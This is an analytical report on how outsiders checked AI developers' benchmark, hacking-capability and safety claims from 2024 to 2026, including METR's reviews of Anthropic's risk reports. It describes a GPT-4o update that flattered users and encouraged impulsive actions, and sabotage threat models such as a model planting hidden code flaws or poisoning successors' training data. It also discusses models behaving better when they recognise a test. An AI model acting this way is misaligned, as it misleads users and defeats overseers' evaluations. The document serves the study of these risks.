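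Epoch AI chose one model per company, which left out the smaller, cheaper models that many customers use. It also tested the claims that developers had most reason to get right, since outsiders are most likely to check a leading model's score on a famous benchmark. Developers also choose which benchmark scores to publish, and retesting those scores cannot reveal bad results that a company left out. Retests also cannot detect memorised answers, because both the original score and the retest score would be too high if the questions were in the training data.

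### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its o3 model. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that o3 could solve more than 25% of the math benchmark FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power spent on each answer, while every other available model solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

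The retest gave no evidence that OpenAI had made up its figure. The company's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different set of reasoning tests, had tested the preview and said that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for use in products. Every released version used less computing power than the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did significantly worse than the preview on the foundation's tests, so the drop was not limited to mathematics.

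Epoch AI had also used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI might have used an older set of 180. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the older set means 45 problems solved. If the newer set kept all the old problems, a model that solved only those 45 would still have scored 15.5%.

OpenAI's claim was therefore too high for the product, though it may have been accurate for the model it tested. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, wrote that o3 had performed worse than OpenAI had stated, which is true only if Crouse and OpenAI were describing the same model. The clearest fault was selective emphasis. Chen compared the best-case figure with his rivals' 2%, which made o3 look more than twelve times as good as any competitor. With OpenAI's own lower figure, it would have looked about five times as good.

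OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owned them, as Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, a set that Epoch AI was still finalising when it published the clarification. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them. OpenAI's access does not show that it trained o3 on the solutions, but o3's score alone cannot rule that out. A result on the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld would be much better evidence.

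Published scores still depend on the setup, and they can change within hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a draft of its announcement listed the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, one of the foundation's tests, as 98.6%, and the live version listed it as 99.99%. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation's own assessment found 99.9%, which supports OpenAI's claim, but only when Astra had a particularly powerful setup.

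The scores OpenAI published for other models changed much more. On one benchmark, its figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and later rose to 83%. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. But the Fable score kept changing after the announcement was public, and by far more than any gap in the GPQA table. A developer's scores for competitors' models need more checking than its scores for its own, because the developer has less experience running those models and less reason to get the best results from them.

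### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site ranks models by converting these votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. In April 2025, Meta admitted that it had promoted benchmark scores for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it gave developers. The votes were real and nobody had altered the scores, but the claim was misleading for anyone who wanted to use the public version, because people had voted for a different one.

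Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was not significantly higher than Epoch AI's, although the gap was the largest of the eight. A company can therefore report its score on a standard test accurately and still mislead people about another test.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million votes on 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately in one month before the release of Llama 4. In their simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the published rating by about 100 points. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

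Part of that gain can be real, and the rest is luck. If the versions differ in quality, a developer that picks the highest scorer will tend to find a better model. But suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and randomness in the votes gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points above the true level on average, even if every vote is honest and correctly counted. Testing 27 versions gave Meta the opportunity to benefit from such luck, but the number of versions is not enough to determine how much it gained.

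Developers can also train their models on the kinds of requests Arena visitors make. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a model has improved at those kinds of requests, but it may be no better at anything else. Developers also had unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly published weights had together received less than 30%.

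Several members of the research team work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than rival models. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis. Their main recommendation is that nobody should be able to withdraw a score after submitting a model. This would make it easier to see how many attempts lay behind a high rating, whether or not the team's criticisms are correct.

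### Hacking claims in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It considered the model so dangerous that it restricted access, but sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating. AISI tested the model that month and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI found continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

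Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used public evidence to assess the two skills separately. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic's claim about exploitation is well supported, since even the low end of the interval for Mythos is above the trend.

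The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to partners who used its model, Mythos, to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Mozilla, however, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws are serious.

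Anthropic was therefore right about one skill and may have claimed too much about the other. Epoch AI's review is less independent than its GPQA comparison, because Epoch compiled existing results instead of rerunning the tests. Some of those results came from outside bodies such as AISI, but others came from OpenAI's system cards and a benchmark that Anthropic built.

OpenAI's initial judgment of GPT-6 Astra was more cautious. Before the release, OpenAI said the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one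 level lower, at "High".

AISI then tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones. AISI had deliberately left no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the third model, Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

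This retest, by a government body with no product to sell, supported a high claim about the Astra models and was consistent with a lower one about Sol. But it covers only one simulated network, so it bears mainly on the second way of reaching the threshold and cannot confirm success against many real systems. The conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't show what the public could do with it.

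Another outside test gave a less dramatic picture of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges based on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly stronger than Sol, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. On its own, the last row might suggest that Astra had reached its limit well short of Critical, while AISI's result alone might suggest that it could break into anything. The difficulty labels are also a poor predictor of how well a model will do. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. These differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that struggles with an easier task must fail at a harder one.

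### When a better test raises the score

The disputes over o3 and Llama 4 were about claims that overstated the models' abilities. Claims that a model can't do something tend to understate its abilities, as later testers show when they get better results from it than the first testers did.

Sometimes the model has changed. Anthropic gave some testers an early version of Mythos Preview, then kept training the model. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so people who called the two about equal were right about the version they had seen. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If the early version was about three months ahead of the trend, like GPT-5.5, and the April version was seven months ahead, the further training added the equivalent of four months of progress. That estimate is rough because the intervals for GPT-5.5 and the April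 version overlap. Still, a developer that declared a model safe after testing an early version could be wrong by the release date even if it made no mistake in the test.

More computing power can raise the score of an unchanged model. In AISI's experiments, larger token budgets let the best models complete hacking tasks about seven times as long as they could with smaller ones. The gap between o3's scores of more than 25% and about 10% also suggests a large effect, but it is weaker evidence because the model and perhaps the problems differed between the tests too.

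Developers also differ in how many attempts they give a model, which affects its score. Most of the hacking benchmarks in Epoch AI's review give a model one try. OpenAI gives its models 16 tries at each of its simulated networks, and Anthropic gives its models eight at a benchmark of financial software. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will score 20% with one try, 83% with eight and 97% with 16. The one-try score is the best guide to the model's reliability, while the 16-try score is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. A developer could accurately quote the higher score to advertise its model or the lower one to stay below a capability threshold.

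Prompting can have a similar effect. On one benchmark of flaws in web browser software, the testers ran models with and without "nudging", and Epoch AI used the higher result. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it would exaggerate how well the model works for someone who asks once and accepts the answer.

These comparisons show that a score can rise a great deal after the first test, but not how often developers are wrong when they say a model cannot do something. To measure that, outsiders would need a list of such statements, with the prompts, tools, number of tries and budget behind each one, and would have to retest the same model with more of each. In its early statement about Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, so it made no claim of inability that a better test could overturn.

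### When models run out of test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Saturation helped hide the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, so they looked about equal until researchers released harder tests.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%, which makes saturation easy to miss. One benchmark asks models to exploit 898 known flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack it requires. If the true share is 65%, a model that scores 60% has exploited about 92% of the flaws it could. Treating the other 40% as the model's failures would badly underestimate its ability.

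METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, has a related problem. It is hard to estimate when a model solves most of even the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite also has few very long tasks, and the human working time for many of them is a guess, which adds to the uncertainty.

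Opus 4.6 was also the model for which Anthropic surveyed its staff after its automated tests saturated. Neither the tests nor METR's estimate could set a tight upper limit on the model's capabilities. Setting such a limit has become harder with later models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

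Outside evaluators misjudge the limits too. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a true success rate of about 78% would do that only 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate on this network is unlikely to be lower than that. The runs don't show how well protected a network would have to be to keep it out.

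Evaluators can still measure progress on a saturated test by recording time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on Zero Energy, but the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

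## Outside reviews of developers' safety arguments

Outsiders can check a model's published score by rerunning the test, but to judge whether the score is a good reason to call the model safe, they have to review the developer's argument. Some reviewers have worked only from developers' published reports. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments with access to private evidence.

### What published test reports left out

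In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a leading model and published test results as evidence that it was not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined the results on biological weapons and hacking. The models often scored high, and the companies mostly did not explain why the results indicated safety.

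OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have crossed its threshold. Its evidence on o3 came from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described the first as nearly saturated, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These scores don't rule out that ability, and OpenAI did not say what scores would have convinced it that o3 had crossed the threshold. It also said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them.

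Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because the model might have dangerous biological abilities, but decided that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous if that were true. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated computer networks than an older model, which had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind's model scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest that it was safe, but the company didn't say what score would have changed its mind.

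Stein-Perlman also argued that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were. On a set of AI research problems, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24, but METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. That 0.30 gap is ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic warned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

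Meta made the largest error of this kind. When other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better methods for eliciting the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its test could not support that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, and said there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. A reader of the post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that existing tests did not require a model to remember and learn over a long project, so a model could outscore experts on all of them and still be little use to an attacker. The argument may be right, but the companies had not published it, so nobody could check whether it was their reason.

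Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped to write for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a report should state, for instance, how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it and how well human experts did. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

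OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice from all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, including 8 fully.

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave a sample question or a full description of its elicitation, and none stated concretely what results would have disproved its conclusion. OpenAI does set internal thresholds in advance to indicate when a model may be dangerous. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but did not say how it would combine the results into an overall judgment.

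Some omissions change how readers interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before that recommendation, so its choice of format is no sign of bad faith, but the published comparison understated o3's progress.

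Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and one kind of test. They chose those reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably less detailed. They also thought reporting had become more detailed over time. A developer may withhold details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the developer reasoned badly. Finding out whether it did requires seeing the private evidence.

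### Reviews with private evidence

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the first of METR's inside reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments. The table compares it with three later ones.

| Argument reviewed | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | View of the conclusion | View of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Full report, an internal critique, sample data, staff interviews | Withheld small parts of its own report | Agreed that risk was very low | Good enough, with three significant issues |
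| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Full report and other private material | Withheld parts of its own report | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February report (May 2026) | The report and some private material | Could veto the review, but removed nothing | Agreed that risk was very low | Inadequate |
| Automated research, August report (November 2026) | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could remove private information from the review | Agreed that risk was low | Thought the models might already have crossed a threshold |

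METR agreed with the risk rating every time. It found the reasoning sufficient only in the first review, and even there it had objections.

That first case concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting a hidden flaw in code or poisoning its successors' training data. Its case depended mainly on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

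METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. It objected that Anthropic had not specified which tasks counted as complex. A model might need to write out its reasoning to plan an elaborate sabotage, but it could pursue a bad goal in simple ways without writing anything down. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought Anthropic's tests could have missed a lot of it. It still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

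METR also thought Anthropic might have slightly understated what Opus 4 could do. With very expensive scaffolding, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, the model could plausibly have done hour-long software tasks reliably. METR did not think this affected the conclusion, since a model would need to be far more capable than that to pose a serious sabotage risk. It also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which errors would overturn the conclusion. Reed and colleagues had found the same omission in all three companies' reports.

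Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original ones. The revisions improved the report, but they also make Anthropic's unaided reasoning look better than it was if judged by the final count of issues. In 2026, METR instead published two reviews of each of the two February arguments, one of the original version and one of a revised version, and told readers to rely on the first.

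METR mainly doubted Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 had harmful tendencies. The model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

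METR also relied on this kind of later evidence when it accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research. No developer has such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

A reviewer's agreement that a risk is low is also weak evidence of a developer's good judgment when the risk has been low for nearly every model so far. If one model in a hundred could cause a catastrophe, a developer that called all hundred safe without testing any would be right 99 times, and an honest reviewer would agree with it almost every time. The quality of the developer's reasoning is a better guide to whether it would recognise the dangerous model.

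Anthropic's reasoning seems to have become harder to defend as its models improved. In 2025 the company pointed to the mistakes Opus 4 made on long tasks, and METR found that persuasive. For Opus 4.6, which passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill, the company relied on a survey of 16 employees. The arguments covered different risks, though, so METR's less favorable later verdicts don't prove that Anthropic became a worse judge of its models.

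### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", mattered because of a threshold in its safety policy, which it had updated since its February report. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version that took effect in July has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the reason, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

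In the private version of the report, which it gave to METR, Anthropic put the figure just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since one of Anthropic's own indicators gave 1.97.

A reader of the public report could not have told whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3, since both are below a factor of two. The public sentence also left out Anthropic's view that the true figure might be above two, the most relevant fact for judging whether the company had reached its threshold.

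In its November review, METR could accept that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk and still think they had plausibly crossed the threshold, because the threshold is meant to give warning before models become dangerous. If METR was right about the threshold, Anthropic had understated its models' effect on research, but its safety claim was still correct.

### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks on the project, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, but did not ask to use those models.

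Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
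| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models on AECI, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the third row gives a better idea of how much the index alone can establish.

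METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

It also matters whether progress jumped once or is continuing at a faster rate. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted quite well.

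If the index used to rise by 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 4 points plus growth of 24.5 points would add 28.5 points in the first year, or 1.9 times the old pace. In the second year, without another jump, the pace would be only 1.63 times the old one. This is one amateur's fit to a few points, but readers who have only the published chart can't easily rule it out.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

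"Twice as fast" can mean twice the past pace or twice the pace without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as in METR's figure, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI is then making progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI. Read that way, "not yet by a factor of 2" could be true even if progress had doubled compared with the past. But Anthropic's threshold is a comparison with the past, so this reading would not show that the company was below it.

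Individual researchers can speed up far more than the company's overall progress does. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, estimated how much faster people must be working if overall progress has doubled. Capabilities grow because developers use more training compute and find better methods. If better methods normally supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If better methods normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

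Cotra allowed for a two- to threefold speedup in progress. She assumed that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. With computing power fixed, progress grows with the square root of researchers' work, so their work must speed up four to nine times. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

Her result is close to the average of 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in an informal Slack poll. The match only weakly supports either number, because different assumptions could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

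### Evidence the public could not see

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also quoted Anthropic's explanation that the company was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

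In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's cuts to its sabotage report and judged them reasonable, partly because they were small and the report marked where they were. The 2026 cuts were much larger. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for them without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the cuts left outsiders less able to check METR's work, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

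This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a rival. But outsiders can't tell whether each removed passage would have helped a rival, or whether the missing evidence would lead them to a higher or lower figure than METR's.

News coverage left out much of the uncertainty that METR did publish. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That fairly summarises METR's main estimate, but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

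### Bias, rounding or real uncertainty

Anthropic changed its public position within a few days in November. In a filing for its planned share sale, it said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

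The change doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong, because three months had passed and Anthropic had newer models. The "factor of 2" threshold is also harder to apply than it sounds, because it is relative to the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained, while METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's best stretch in that period was a tenth faster than its average, twice the average pace would be only 1.8 times the best. METR warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase.

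If METR's interval for the index is treated as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is a little under 40%. That calculation uses data up to October and ignores the other sources of error. It was therefore impossible to tell from the index alone which side of the line Anthropic was on.

But uncertainty does not explain the wording. Anthropic could have written "about two" or "probably just under two, but possibly more", and either would have described its private estimate better than "not yet by a factor of 2". The phrase it chose put the company below the threshold, where it had fewer obligations, which looks like rounding in a convenient direction. The error was small, since 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, but a small error can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold.

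The "expect" part of the threshold makes the August wording harder to defend. A developer that estimates its acceleration at just below two and thinks AI will soon help more has good reason to expect a figure above two before long. Anthropic's best counterargument is that it thought its estimate was probably too high. If it believed the real figure was nearer 1.5, it could reasonably have expected to stay below two for a while.

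There are too few cases to establish bias, which would require repeated errors in the same direction. But two errors by Anthropic both made its models look further from a threshold than the evidence justified. In February it counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and in August it left out its own doubts about the factor of two.

However, outsiders with no stake in the threshold had also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before he wrote, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which was higher than the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove self-interest. Anthropic also gave METR the private text that showed the difference between its two versions and let METR describe it, and a company determined to mislead people would probably have done neither.

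The most likely explanation is that Anthropic really was unsure and described its uncertainty in the way that suited it. Comparing public and private wording in cases where the private estimate was slightly above a threshold would test this, but no such pair of documents is public. If Anthropic publicly wrote "about two" rather than "more than two" in such a case, that would be strong evidence of convenient rounding.

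### One company and one reviewer

Nearly all of this evidence is about Anthropic, because Anthropic let METR examine its arguments and publish the faults. Other developers may have reasoned better or worse in private. Ranking companies by the number of published criticisms would put the most open one near the bottom and discourage the others from allowing similar reviews.

Access also varied within the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the section for METR using only the internal August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions after hearing the company's comments. METR had far more information for the two reviews it published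 in November. It also had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

Anthropic still decided what METR could see. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that split, so the public has no outside assessment of it.

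METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise the missing evidence could affect its future access to companies.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite this dependence, calling the February evidence inadequate and disagreeing publicly about the August threshold. But readers can't tell whether METR softened or withheld other criticisms, and METR can't easily detect a problem that neither the records nor the staff it consulted revealed.

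Other reviewers are less independent. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the internal critique that METR read in 2025, and the August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment argument. Neither can replace a second outside group with the same private evidence. METR's own team was not unanimous about the acceleration after seeing the same records, so another group might well have reached a different estimate.

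## Incidents that tested developers' safety claims

An incident sometimes shows that the conclusion of a developer's safety argument is false, while a reviewer can find flaws in the argument without learning whether its conclusion is false. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic judged something acceptable or under control and later had to admit that it was not. Two earlier precautions, for GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4, may have been excessive.

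### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It thought the change was fairly subtle and did not announce it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who test each model by hand had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, which is excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

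The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's explanations, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

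The trial with users could not make up for the missing test. OpenAI judged the trial partly by how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and it had also used such clicks as a reward when training the update. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the fault itself may have partly caused the good result.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

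### Eleven months without filters

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". For its more capable models, it relied heavily on filters that block dangerous answers in real time, and it expected these filters to fail rarely. It offered outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new, widely usable way around the filters, and more than 100 hackers took part each month. It also said the models were available without filters to up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users of a government product with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

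That description left out about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any of their roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the vendors had vetted these people, but often too loosely to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

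The same fault stopped Anthropic from recording suspicious conversations, so its normal reviews could not have found them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, argues that such a gap is serious whatever its consequences. Anthropic disclosed the gap publicly in August, four months after it ended.

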